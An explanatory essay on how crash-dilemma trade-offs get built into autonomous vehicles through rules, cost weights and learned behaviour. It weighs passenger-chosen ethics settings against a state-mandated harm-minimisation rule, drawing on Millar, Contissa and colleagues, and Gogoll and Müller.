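# Building crash decisions and other ethical trade-offs into autonomous machines, and the charge of paternalism

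## What it means to program a moral choice into a machine

An autonomous vehicle does all the driving itself, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. Some crashes will still be unavoidable, and what the vehicle does in them depends on choices people made before the journey, when they wrote its software or trained it. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether anyone should make those choices in advance and, if so, who.

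A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street with one passenger aboard when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, too close for the car to stop in time. If the car brakes in its lane, it will probably hit the pedestrian. If it brakes and swerves left, it may hit a wall and injure the passenger. If it swerves right, it may hit a bystander on the pavement. This is a crash dilemma, a situation in which every action open to the vehicle will probably harm someone, so the choice of action affects who is harmed.

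As US president in 2016, Barack Obama raised almost the same case and asked "who's setting up those rules?" *Social Impact*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook that quotes him, answers that the designer has to decide, either explicitly or implicitly. A team decides implicitly if it never discusses what the car should do when a pedestrian steps out, because the car will still do something.

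### Levels of automation

The level of automation determines how much of the decision falls to software. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, and the International Organization for Standardization define six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in their joint 2021 document *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. At levels 1 and 2, the software helps with steering or speed while a human driver supervises. From level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on.

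At level 3 a person must stay ready to take over. When the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person resumes control. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a traffic-jam feature for freeways comes upon a crash scene, and the person takes the wheel and steers around it. A level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, without such help. After a fault, a driverless car that keeps to a mapped part of a city centre might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. Level 5 removes the restriction to particular areas and conditions.

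Neither a handover nor pulling over does much to protect the pedestrian. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so a handover that takes several seconds ends well after the collision. Pulling over can help when a sensor fails, but not when someone is already right in front of the car. At levels 3 to 5, the taxonomy assigns the task of avoiding crashes and reducing their severity to the system itself.

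Level 4 is already an ordinary commercial service in some places. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had extended its driverless rides to 14 US cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

### How a vehicle selects a path

The car in the example runs through a short cycle, over and over, for as long as it drives.

An autonomous vehicle starts by detecting what is around it. In Waymo's vehicles, one component merges data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a set of objects, according to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025). The software then predicts how other road users will move. Because this is uncertain, the planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) represents each person's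 future position as a spread of probabilities around a most likely path.

The trajectory planner then compares possible paths for the next few seconds and selects one. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests sixteen hand-written planners. One common type draws many smooth curves from the car's present position and speed to different sideways offsets and end speeds, then adds candidates for stopping and for following the vehicle in front. It gives each candidate a penalty score, which rises with discomfort, the wrong speed, distance from the intended route, passing close to other road users and leaving the drivable area. The planner selects the candidate with the lowest score among those that hit nothing. The car begins to follow that path, and the cycle starts again with new sensor data.

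In a crash dilemma, every candidate path hits something, so Geisslinger's team sorted the candidates into four grades of validity before scoring them. The planner selects only from the best grade that isn't empty. Once no fully valid path remains, comfort and speed drop out of the score and only risk counts. In the case of the pedestrian, the wall and the bystander, the software therefore makes a moral choice by comparing a few risk scores and taking the lowest, and its code doesn't have to mention a moral choice at all.

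### Three ways a trade-off enters

The most visible way to program a moral choice is to write an explicit rule, such as that the car must never mount a pavement with someone on it, or that it must brake in its lane whenever a collision is certain. Rules can also restrict what the software may consider. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age and gender out of their estimate of harm, so their planner cannot favour a child over a pensioner on grounds of age. Developers can even place rules on top of a system that learned to drive from data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. It does not explain what the layer does in the case that matters here, when every path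 risks a collision.

A moral choice is harder to see when it is made through a weight in the scoring function, because the code contains only a number and no rule such as "protect the passenger". Suppose, with invented figures, that braking in the lane gives the pedestrian a 40 per cent chance of serious injury and the passenger none, while swerving towards the wall gives the pedestrian 5 per cent and the passenger 30. The planner adds up the risks and picks the option with the lower score. If it counts both people equally, braking scores 40 and swerving scores 35, so the car swerves. If it counts the passenger's injuries one and a half times as much, swerving scores 50 and the car brakes in its lane. The decision changes at a weight of about 1.17.

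A random search can also set that number. *Look* set its planner's cost weights this way. For one benchmark, the search tried settings on 120 recorded driving scenes and judged them by how closely the planner matched the human driver's path and how often it collided. People chose those criteria, and the search determined the balance between caution and progress.

A neural network can also learn a trade-off from driving data. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names two main methods for systems that learn the whole driving task: imitation learning, in which the network copies recorded drivers, and reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error under rewards and penalties. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, defended the learned approach in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), with the example of a puddle on a two-way road. Driving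 through it makes a splash, while driving around it means entering the oncoming lane and risking a head-on crash. He argued that engineers struggle to assign explicit values to these outcomes, but that the answer is obvious to a person who sees that the road is empty, and a network can learn it from people.

Elluswamy goes further in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. "Self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems," he wrote, adding that by training on human data they learn values "aligned with what humans value". The puddle example does not support so broad a claim. Recordings show what drivers did, which includes speeding and tailgating, and very few can show a driver choosing which of two people to hit. Tesla does search its fleet's recordings for rare events, which should help with hazards in general. But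 such a network's choice between the pedestrian and the wall would still be largely an extrapolation from ordinary driving. With reinforcement learning, designers must again choose numbers, in this case the size of the penalty for each kind of collision.

The industry now relies much more on machine learning. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Tesla, Waymo and the start-up Wayve came to train large networks on the whole driving task, whereas engineers once wrote separate components largely by hand. Waymo keeps distinct modules that its engineers can test one by one. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' reliance on a single network introduces risks, though Waymo has an obvious interest in the comparison.

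Hand-written planners remain competitive in research, though. Look replaced only the planner in UniAD, a research model that learned to drive end to end. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of the sixteen hand-written planners scored better than the learned one, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. That planner had no advantage against cars that steered straight at the test vehicle. Those scenarios are the closest to a crash dilemma, so the result gives little reason to think that hand-written planners handle one better. But it means that writing the trade-offs down is still a practical option.

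"Hard-coding" a moral choice covers both explicit rules and weights that developers fix before release. A learned behavior is not hard-coded, though it may be just as fixed once the car is on the road, because nobody wrote it or can identify it by reading the program. A weight that the passenger can adjust is partly hard-coded, since the developers set the range and the passenger picks the value.

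### The trolley problem and the designer's position

Most writing on crash dilemmas borrows from the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only stay on a track where five people are working or steer onto another where there is one. Most people think the driver may turn towards the one. In 1976 Judith Jarvis Thomson added a variant in which the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think this is wrong, although one person again dies in place of five. In 1985 Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander beside a switch, who is not in charge of the trolley and could walk away. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, treats the problem as a paradox because people judge the cases differently even though the numbers are the same. Stanford HAI's *Designing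 Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) describes the two moral views behind the dispute. One holds that the right act is the one that leaves fewer people dead, and the other that each person has a right not to be intentionally put in harm's way by others.

Foot's driver sees the people on the tracks and has an instant to decide for one tram on one occasion. A motorist who swerves badly in a panic can expect some forgiveness because he too has little time. The designer of an autonomous vehicle has months and can consult colleagues and crash statistics, but knows nothing about the particular people whom the decision will affect. The same software then runs in every car of the fleet. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Over that many rides, a slight change in a weight,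 too small for anyone to notice on a single trip, could mean a few more injuries among cyclists, say, and a few fewer among passengers.

The thought experiment also supplies certainties that a planner never has. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* objects to the whole analogy for this reason. A car makes a long sequence of decisions from incomplete information, and the essay argues that the ethical question lies in the objectives engineers give the system. So in the case of the pedestrian who steps out from behind the parked van, how fast the car approached with its view blocked matters as much as which way it swerved.

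### Who chooses the setting

An ethics setting is any rule or parameter that determines how a machine trades one person's safety against another's. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović distinguishes three options, whose abbreviations are common in the literature. With a personal ethics setting (PES), the owner or passenger chooses. With a mandatory ethics setting (MES), the law or a binding standard imposes one setting on all vehicles. With no ethics setting (NES), the vehicle has no programmed rule for choosing one human life over another.

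On the invented figures above, a car whose passenger had chosen self-protection would stay in its lane. A mandatory rule of harm minimisation, which requires the action with the least expected total harm, would send every car towards the wall. A car with no setting might brake as hard as it can, and the pedestrian may still die, but not because an instruction ranked one life below another.

Bracanović also assumes that personal settings will be mostly selfish and that a mandatory setting will be impartial, for instance by saving the greatest number. Both are predictions about what people or states would choose, and the definitions do not depend on them. A passenger could choose to spare pedestrians, and a state could order every car to protect its occupants. Learned driving is harder to classify. If nobody gives a network a rule for ranking lives, it meets the wording of "no setting", but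 its learned behaviour may still favour some people over others.

One of two complaints that come up with every option is that any fixed choice between lives is wrong, no matter who makes it. In a 2017 report that Bracanović quotes, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister said that human lives must not be "offset" against each other. Bracanović makes this complaint about settings chosen by passengers as well as those chosen by the state.

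The other complaint is that a fixed choice is paternalistic. The same commission warned that a state which prescribed the "correct" ethical course would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner". Strictly, paternalism means overriding a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good. The commission uses the word more broadly, since a rule that may sacrifice the passenger is hardly for the passenger's benefit. A personal setting would answer this complaint but not the first. A law against all programmed choices between lives would stop anyone from ranking lives in advance, which would answer the first complaint, but it would also take the decision away from the passenger.

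## The case for letting the passenger choose

In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), the philosopher Jason Millar argues that passengers should decide how their car behaves in a crash dilemma, because medicine already lets patients make similar decisions about devices in their own bodies. He builds most of the argument on the example of a heart implant and applies it to cars at the end.

### From a heart implant to a car

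In medicine, a moral proxy is a person, often a relative, who makes healthcare decisions for a patient who cannot. Courts in Canada and the United States expect the proxy to choose what the patient would have chosen. This is hard for relatives, who have feelings and interests of their own. Millar cites a case in British Columbia where parents refused a routine operation for their severely disabled seven-year-old son because they thought it would only prolong his suffering. The province's Supreme Court found that the refusal was not in the boy's best interests. According to Millar, an ideal proxy would make no decision and would only pass on the patient's wishes.

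He then describes Jane, a fictional patient based on first-person accounts, who has an implanted defibrillator that shocks her heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Three years after the operation it fires repeatedly during a meeting at work, each shock like a kick from a horse, and saves her life. Without the implant, other people would have had to find her, call an ambulance and try to revive her. The implant makes the attempt automatically unless it is switched off, in which case no attempt happens, just as if paramedics had followed an order not to resuscitate her. Leaving it on or switching it off therefore carries out a decision about resuscitation, and to that extent the device acts as a proxy.

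This is an argument against "technological neutrality", the view behind the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do". Millar says engineers need only treat the device as if it were a proxy and ask whose decision it carries out, so the argument doesn't require the device to have a mind. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* places self-driving cars in a similar position, since they process information and act without continuous human input but cannot bear moral responsibility themselves.

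The settled view in medical ethics is that the decision belongs to the patient. Until the later twentieth century, doctors commonly decided for their patients and sometimes lied to them. The modern standard is informed consent, which requires that patients understand their options, have a reasonably full set of them, choose without pressure and can change their minds at any time. Jane cannot switch off her own defibrillator, and Millar thinks she should be able to. He accepts safeguards against switching it off by accident, but not letting anyone block a competent patient's deliberate choice. Medical ethicists still defend the core of this position. *Who Controls the Medical Technology Placed in Our Bodies?* (Dudzinski, Krishnamurthy and Ford, 2025) describes a hospice patient who wanted his defibrillator turned off so that it would not prolong his dying, and the ethics consultants supported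 him.

Millar's driving example is the tunnel case. Steve is alone in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road, trips and blocks the entrance. The car cannot stop in time, so it must either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve.

Whatever the car does, it carries out somebody's decision. If engineers at Google had programmed it to go straight whenever it was not legally at fault, it would be acting as Google's proxy. Yet Steve might believe he ought to risk his own life for a child. Millar concludes that Steve is the right person to decide, because his life, not the manufacturer's, is directly at risk. Designers should therefore tell users about the moral consequences of the settings and, within reason, leave the choice to them. In *An ethical dilemma* (2014), a shorter essay for Robohub, he adds that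 the tunnel case has no correct answer, so a single answer for everyone would be arbitrary. A very old passenger might always sacrifice herself for a child, and a committed animal lover might choose the wall even to spare a deer.

The comparison with medicine fails because Steve's choice may kill the child, whereas Jane risks only her own life if she switches off her defibrillator. Millar compares Steve's stake with the manufacturer's, and Steve's is obviously greater, but the child has as much at stake as Steve and gets no say. Informed consent doesn't allow one patient to decide that another should die. A car that always protected its occupants would wrong a passenger who wanted it to hit the wall, and Millar's argument is a good one for letting that passenger choose. It is a much weaker argument for letting a passenger choose to hit the child.

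### When the maker guesses right

Suppose Google's engineers program the car to go straight, and Steve would have chosen the same if asked. Millar holds that even then "it is always paternalistic to keep Steve out of the decision-making loop". Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a competent patient without asking has done wrong even if the patient would have agreed. People must also be able to revise their consent. If Steve has a child of his own and changes his mind about the tunnel, he can change a setting he controls, whereas a program that happened to match his earlier views will stay the same.

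But "always" may be too strong. Carmakers already decide how forcefully an airbag inflates, which can injure some occupants while it saves others, and few drivers expect a say in it. Millar's doctoral thesis, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, also from 2015, is more moderate. It tries to identify "unacceptable forms of paternalism" and separates decisions that people may permissibly delegate to a machine from those they may not. On this view, leaving the passenger out of a decision is a serious wrong only when the decision is serious enough, as it surely is in the tunnel case. There is a separate dispute about whether "paternalism" is the right word for a rule that protects someone other than the passenger.

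### What readers said about the tunnel

In June 2014 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on the ethics of robots, put the tunnel case to readers of a robotics website, with Millar's help. According to Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 93 men and 20 women took part. Of these, 64 per cent said that a car carrying them should go straight and kill the child, and 36 per cent said it should swerve and kill them. In both groups, almost half found the question easy. Asked who should determine the car's response, 44 per cent named the passenger, 33 per cent lawmakers and 12 per cent manufacturers or designers.

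A follow-up article, Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), gives respondents' reasons. Among those who would go straight, 32 per cent said the child was at fault for being there and 20 per cent said a car should put its passenger first. "I bought the car. It should protect me," one wrote. Another 13 per cent thought people would not buy cars that did anything else. Among those who would swerve, 36 per cent gave altruistic reasons, and 11 per cent said that people accept a risk when they get into such a car. More than half of the reasons for letting passengers decide concerned their freedom to choose. Those who wanted lawmakers to decide mostly wanted impartial decisions, democratic legitimacy or one set of rules for all cars.

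In an article for The Conversation, Millar took the poll to suggest that designers who claim this authority risk making cars less ethical or at least less trustworthy. The poll is too weak to show that. The respondents were readers of a robotics site who chose to take part, and men outnumbered women by more than four to one. Some had probably just read the essay in which Millar linked to the poll and argued that designers should not decide. Respondents had to imagine themselves as the passenger, not as the child's parent. Even in a random sample of 113 people, a lead of 44 to 33 per cent could easily arise by chance. The answers do show that some people disagree about the tunnel case and feel sure of their view. That fits Millar's claim that the case has no correct answer, but people also disagree confidently about questions that have correct answers.

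### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, the legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a knob that lets passengers choose how their car acts in a crash. It has three positions. In the altruist position, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In the impartial position, the car counts every life equally and minimises deaths. In the egoist position, the car always saves its passengers. A passenger could change the setting before each trip, for example when travelling with a child.

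They apply the knob to three scenarios, all with certain deaths.

| If the car stays on course | If the car swerves | Altruist | Impartial | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians die | One passer-by dies | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| One pedestrian dies | The passenger dies | Swerves | Follows a preset default or picks at random | Stays on course |
| Several pedestrians die | The passenger dies | Swerves | Swerves | Stays on course |

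Real crashes involve probabilities, so the paper also describes a knob that turns continuously. Its position, x, is the weight given to the passenger's life, and another person's life gets a weight of 1 − x. At x = 0.6, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as a pedestrian's. The car takes the action with the lower weighted risk of death.

In the scenario with one pedestrian and one passenger, swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. With weights of 0.6 for the passenger and 0.4 for the pedestrian, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 per cent, staying on course would score only 0.28, and the car would not swerve. An impartial car still would, because 50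 per cent is less than 70. With one person on each side, the car protects its passenger whenever the ratio of the weights (here 1.5) is greater than the ratio of the pedestrian's risk to the passenger's (1.8 in the first case, 1.4 in the second).

The number of people at risk also affects the decision. With four passengers in the car and two pedestrians ahead, the first set of figures becomes 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 for swerving and 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 for staying on course, so the car now stays on course even though the knob setting hasn't changed.

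At an extreme setting of x = 0.95, the car would hit and certainly kill a pedestrian rather than expose its passenger to a 10 per cent risk of death. If a passenger valued their own life at 99 times a stranger's, the car would do the same to avoid a 2 per cent risk, even though swerving would most likely kill nobody. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this, and they leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

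The knob also leaves some choices between lives to other people. In the first row of the table, the passenger is safe either way, so the setting makes no difference and somebody else has to write the rule. Contissa and colleagues favour the fewest expected deaths. They contrast this with the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal, inspired by John Rawls's theory of justice, that the car should take the action that is least bad for whoever fares worst. Suppose that staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90 per cent chance of death, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60 per cent chance. Staying on course means 0.9 expected deaths and swerving means 1.8, so the car should stay on course under the first rule. Under Leben's rule it should swerve, since then nobody faces more than a 60 per cent chance of death. Contissa and colleagues object that a person who did not know which of the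 four they would be should prefer the first rule, which gives them a 22.5 per cent chance of dying instead of 45. Their argument is reasonable, but it concerns what the rule should be for everyone and does not depend on any passenger's preference.

Engineering also limits what a knob can do. A network that learned to drive from recordings may have no single weight for the knob to adjust, so its makers would have to train it to respond to the setting or add a separate layer that does.

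### Necessity and liability

The medical analogy gave little support to a passenger who wants the car to hit the child, but Contissa and colleagues offer a legal argument that covers this passenger too. They first argue that a human driver who did nothing to create the danger could lawfully stay on course in all three scenarios. When the only other victim would be a passer-by, the driver can rely on the distinction between killing someone and letting people die. When the driver's own life is at stake, the defence of necessity applies, even if several pedestrians die. The details vary between countries, but the defence commonly requires a proportionate response to a present danger of serious injury that the accused did not voluntarily cause and could not otherwise avoid.

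A driver may have a legal excuse for an act that a programmer isn't allowed to build into the car, because the programmer is in no danger. Legal scholars disagree about whether the defence of necessity covers a person who kills one stranger to save another. If it doesn't, programming the car to kill either the pedestrian or the passenger is legally doubtful, since the programmer would be choosing arbitrarily between two lives. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system could justify a program that kills several pedestrians to save one passenger.

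The knob gives the choice back to someone whose own life is in danger, so the defence might apply again. The passenger would then escape criminal punishment but might still owe compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for an egoist setting. Manufacturers would have roughly the same duties as they have for ordinary cars. The authors hope this would make autonomous vehicles easier to bring to market, and that people would accept them more readily if they could choose the setting. They fear many people would refuse to ride in cars with a compulsory impartial rule. They also expect that manufacturers, if left to decide, would favour passengers, because passengers are the customers.

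The argument is vulnerable because a passenger may set the knob weeks before the crash, when there is no danger. The paper accepts that choosing in advance removes the excuse of merely letting people die, because the passenger deliberately chose the outcome. It still allows the defence of necessity on the ground that the passenger foresaw a threat to their own life, but a court could just as well treat that foresight as a reason to refuse the defence.

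Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, gives two reasons to doubt that the defence would succeed. The law is lenient towards split-second reactions, but that leniency does not cover a programmer with time to think, and presumably it would not cover a passenger with a knob either. Lin also suggests that whoever brings an autonomous vehicle onto the road introduces the risk, and so may have to bear the worst of the harm when the other party is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If a court agreed, it could hold that the passenger had helped to cause the danger, and the defence would fail on that requirement too. Contissa and colleagues say only that the defence "may apply", and they doubt it most where the passenger's own risk is remote.

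### Lin's objection to adjustable settings

In *Wired* in 2014, Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, called adjustable ethics settings a terrible idea. Big Think's *An Ethics Meter Next to the Odometer?* reported that he thought it a bad idea to give consumers that responsibility. Contissa and colleagues also credit Lin with the argument that if the range includes an illegal setting, the company that offered it is liable along with the passenger who chose it, so a carmaker could not escape liability by leaving the choice to the customer.

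*Self driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners*, a reply published in The Conversation, predicts that manufacturers will want to manage their own risk by letting users choose, and that users will want the choice. Under the policies it describes, a car could value everyone equally, give priority to certain people such as children on a crossing, put its owner first, or do whatever causes the least property damage or legal liability. The predictions may well be right, but they don't answer Lin. The last policy illustrates his worry. If a passenger selected it and the car hit a person to avoid an expensive vehicle, the company that offered the option would share the blame.

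Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, have a better answer. They would let regulators limit which settings are offered, such as by banning any that discriminate by race or gender. They compare this to compulsory seat belts, a small loss of freedom that prevents severe harm, and hold that the duty to protect others outweighs the duty to respect a user's wishes. They also use the point about responsibility to support ethics settings. Without such settings, they argue, the outcome of a crash depends on learning algorithms whose decisions can look random, and it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible. A passenger who has chosen a setting had some control over the outcome and can answer for it.

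Regulators can rule out the worst settings by forbidding some and capping the weight given to the passenger's life, but they then make some of the moral choice for everyone, which gives up part of the original case for letting passengers choose. If protecting others outweighs respecting the user's wishes, it is hard to see why the limits should stop at racist settings and still allow a car to kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a much smaller risk. Soltanzadeh and colleagues accept a mixture, in which manufacturers fix some settings and users adjust the rest. A workable personal setting would probably have to take that form.

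### Passengers who would rather not choose

Contissa and colleagues call the passenger's choice a "task (and burden)". Someone on the way to the supermarket may not want to decide whether the car should kill a child to save them. If they do decide, they may have to live with the result, pay a higher insurance premium and compensate the victim's family. Robotaxi passengers would have to choose a setting for a car they don't own, perhaps once, when they set up an account. Two people sharing a ride might want opposite settings, and the car would have to override one of them.

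Millar anticipated part of this objection. In a 2014 essay for Robohub, he points out that doctors seek explicit consent only when a decision is serious enough, and otherwise assume that the patient agrees. Similarly, he wants car designers to identify the moral choices in a design and ask users only about the grave ones. Asking about everything, he says, would hold back a technology that could reduce crashes overall. On this approach, a designer could decide for the user whether the car slows to let another vehicle merge, a choice that Soltanzadeh and colleagues consider morally significant but much less so than one about life and death.

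That spares passengers most of the questions, but not the one about the tunnel, which is as serious as any. Passengers who decline to answer it will need a default setting. Millar distrusts defaults because a user who doesn't know about a setting hasn't consented to it, and he would rather make people turn on such modes themselves. But his own standard seems to allow a compromise. A patient who tells a surgeon to do whatever she thinks best has made a choice, and so has a passenger who understands and accepts the default.

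So the burden is not a decisive objection to personal settings. But it makes the default very important, since most people would probably keep it, and a manufacturer or regulator would have to choose it. If the default favoured passengers, the roads could fill with self-protecting cars even though hardly any passenger had asked for one. Critics of personal settings expect deliberate choices to lead to much the same result, which they describe as a prisoner's dilemma in which each passenger's attempt to be safer leaves everyone less safe.

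## The case for one mandatory rule

In 2016 the ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that passengers who care about their own safety should want the state to choose their car's ethics setting for them. They claimed that the roads become more dangerous for everyone if people choose their own settings than if all cars follow one rule.

Gogoll and Müller accept that people disagree about what a car should do in a crash dilemma. A liberal society often handles moral disagreement by letting each person decide, which is the reasoning behind personal settings. They think this approach fails for cars because one person's setting changes the risk to other people. For the same reason, they doubt that Millar's medical norms apply to driving.

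### A prisoner's dilemma on the road

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but if all act selfishly, they end up worse off than if all had cooperated. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives a standard version. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each gets two years in prison, and if both inform on each other, each gets five. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets ten. Each suspect therefore does better by informing, which means no prison instead of two years if the other stays silent, and five years instead of ten if the other informs. So both inform and serve five years, when they could have served two by staying silent.

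Gogoll and Müller compare a passenger who chooses harm minimisation to the suspect who stays silent. In *Autonomous cars*, Pan (2022) outlines their argument through a passenger called Johanna, who has a strong reason to make her own car put her life first even if she believes that everyone else's car will minimise harm. According to Bracanović, Gogoll and Müller expect people who started with a moral setting to notice that selfish passengers are taking advantage of them and switch too, until "nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number".

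They illustrate the harm with three people in two cars. Pan reports that a dilemma kills 1.5 people on average if the cars are selfish and one if they minimise harm. These averages hold if two people share a car, the third rides alone, and each car is equally likely to be the one that must choose. A selfish car saves its own occupants, so one person dies when the fuller car chooses and two die when the other does. If the cars minimise harm, the person riding alone always dies. Someone who doesn't yet know which seat they will have has a one-in-two chance of dying with selfish cars and a one-in-three chance under the common rule.

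Gogoll and Müller ask what rule people would agree to if they didn't know which role they would occupy in a crash. Their answer is "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" A promise to follow this rule would not be enough, since Johanna gains by breaking her promise. Carmakers could in theory agree on a standard among themselves, but the industry is spread across the world and its customers would prefer something else. So Gogoll and Müller want the state to impose a standard that binds manufacturers directly.

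### A worked example

A hypothetical country of 10 million people has 1,000 crash dilemmas a year. In each one, a car must either kill three pedestrians or hit a wall and kill its only passenger. Everyone in the country is equally likely to be any of the four people involved.

If every car is selfish, 3,000 pedestrians die each year, or 300 per million inhabitants. If every car is impartial and minimises deaths, 1,000 passengers die each year, or 100 per million. Johanna's risk depends on her car's setting and on everyone else's. Each year she has a 100-in-a-million chance of being the passenger in a dilemma and a 300-in-a-million chance of being one of the pedestrians.

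| Johanna's yearly risk of death, per million | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna impartial | 100 | 400 |
| Johanna selfish | 0 | 300 |

Switching to the selfish setting lowers her risk by 100 in a million in both columns. It also adds 300 in a million to the combined risk of other people, because her car kills three pedestrians in crashes where it would have killed her. Spread over 10 million people, that increase is far too small for anyone to notice. But once everyone has switched, each person's own setting lowers their risk by 100 in a million while other people's settings raise it by 300, so their risk goes from 100 to 300 in a million.

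The outcome depends on there being three pedestrians. With one pedestrian and one passenger, one of whom is certain to die, a general switch to selfish settings would move deaths from passengers to pedestrians without adding any. If the passengers outnumbered the pedestrians, both settings would protect the passengers. So the argument depends on crashes in which protecting the passenger does more harm to others than good to the passenger. This can happen even with one pedestrian, because the passenger has a seat belt, an airbag and a steel frame. A swerve that gives the passenger a 10 per cent risk of death but spares the pedestrian a 90 per cent risk has the same structure as the example.

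### Would passengers choose selfishly?

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) tested Gogoll and Müller's theoretical prediction in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*. They recruited people in the United States online and asked them to program a car that would hit either a wall, endangering its driver, or five pedestrians. Participants believed that three other owners were programming cars at the same time, but a script made the other owners' choices.

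Most participants chose the wall. They did so less often as the driver's risk of serious injury or death rose, and more often as the pedestrians' risk rose. In one experiment, 111 people could state how high the pedestrians' risk must be before the car should swerve, and the average threshold was always below the driver's risk. A threshold somewhat below the driver's risk could still reflect a strong preference for oneself, because with five pedestrians, strict harm minimisation would require swerving as soon as each pedestrian's risk passed a fifth of the driver's.

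The last experiment tested for the drift towards selfishness. Its 200 participants heard what earlier participants had supposedly done when the driver's risk was 90 per cent. One group heard that 55 to 85 per cent had chosen the wall, depending on the risk to the pedestrians, and the other heard that only 5 to 35 per cent had. People moved towards the majority they had heard about, but they did not converge on the selfish choice. Many chose the wall even after hearing that most others had hit the pedestrians.

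This counts against the claim that selfish settings would take over completely. It is weaker evidence against a gradual drift towards them, because each person in that experiment faced only three scenarios and nobody was in danger. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, the selfish option is better for Johanna no matter what others do, so knowing what they chose should not affect her choice. But people who are influenced by the majority might keep a custom of harm minimisation going without any law, or abandon it quickly once selfish settings became common.

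Defenders of a mandate can also reply that selfish settings do harm even if only some passengers choose them. In the worked example, each 10 per cent of passengers who choose the selfish setting adds 200 deaths a year. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022), 186 people in the UK picked a setting, and 23 per cent wanted a car that saves its occupants. That rose to 57 per cent when they imagined a young family member often riding in it. Those shares would mean at least 1,470 and 2,140 deaths in the example instead of 1,000. The mandate would then still save many lives, though fewer than Gogoll and Müller's reasoning implies.

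### People who ride more than they walk

The example also assumed that everyone has the same chance of being in each position. Suppose instead that a commuter rides in autonomous cars twice as much as the average person and crosses streets on foot half as much. Her yearly risk is 200 in a million if all cars are impartial and 150 if all are selfish. She is safer in the selfish world, so she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. On these figures, the same is true of anyone whose exposure as a passenger is more than three times their exposure as a pedestrian, with each measured relative to the average.

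By contrast, someone who never rides in an autonomous car faces the full pedestrian risk from selfish cars, has no setting of his own to adjust and would gain most from a mandate. Income would influence who rides in these cars and who doesn't. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, objected to Mercedes-Benz's plans on the grounds that people who could afford autonomous cars would be safer on the road than people who could not.

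Gogoll and Müller can answer that the commuter would still accept harm minimisation if she did not know in advance how much she would ride. That is a good answer, but it changes the argument. The prisoner's dilemma was supposed to show that a mandate serves passengers' interests in their actual circumstances. It does not serve the commuter's, so the state would have to tell her that the rule is fair even though it makes her less safe. The case for a mandate then rests on an idea of fairness that she might reject, as well as on her wish to stay alive.

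### What if a mandate slows adoption?

Autonomous vehicles could save many more lives by preventing ordinary crashes than by handling dilemmas well. In the survey by Takaguchi and colleagues, people in the UK and Japan said they would be less willing to buy a driverless car if all such cars had to follow the same rule, and this was true for each of three rules. The paper calls this a "utility paradox", because a rule designed to minimise deaths could increase them by keeping people in cars they drive themselves.

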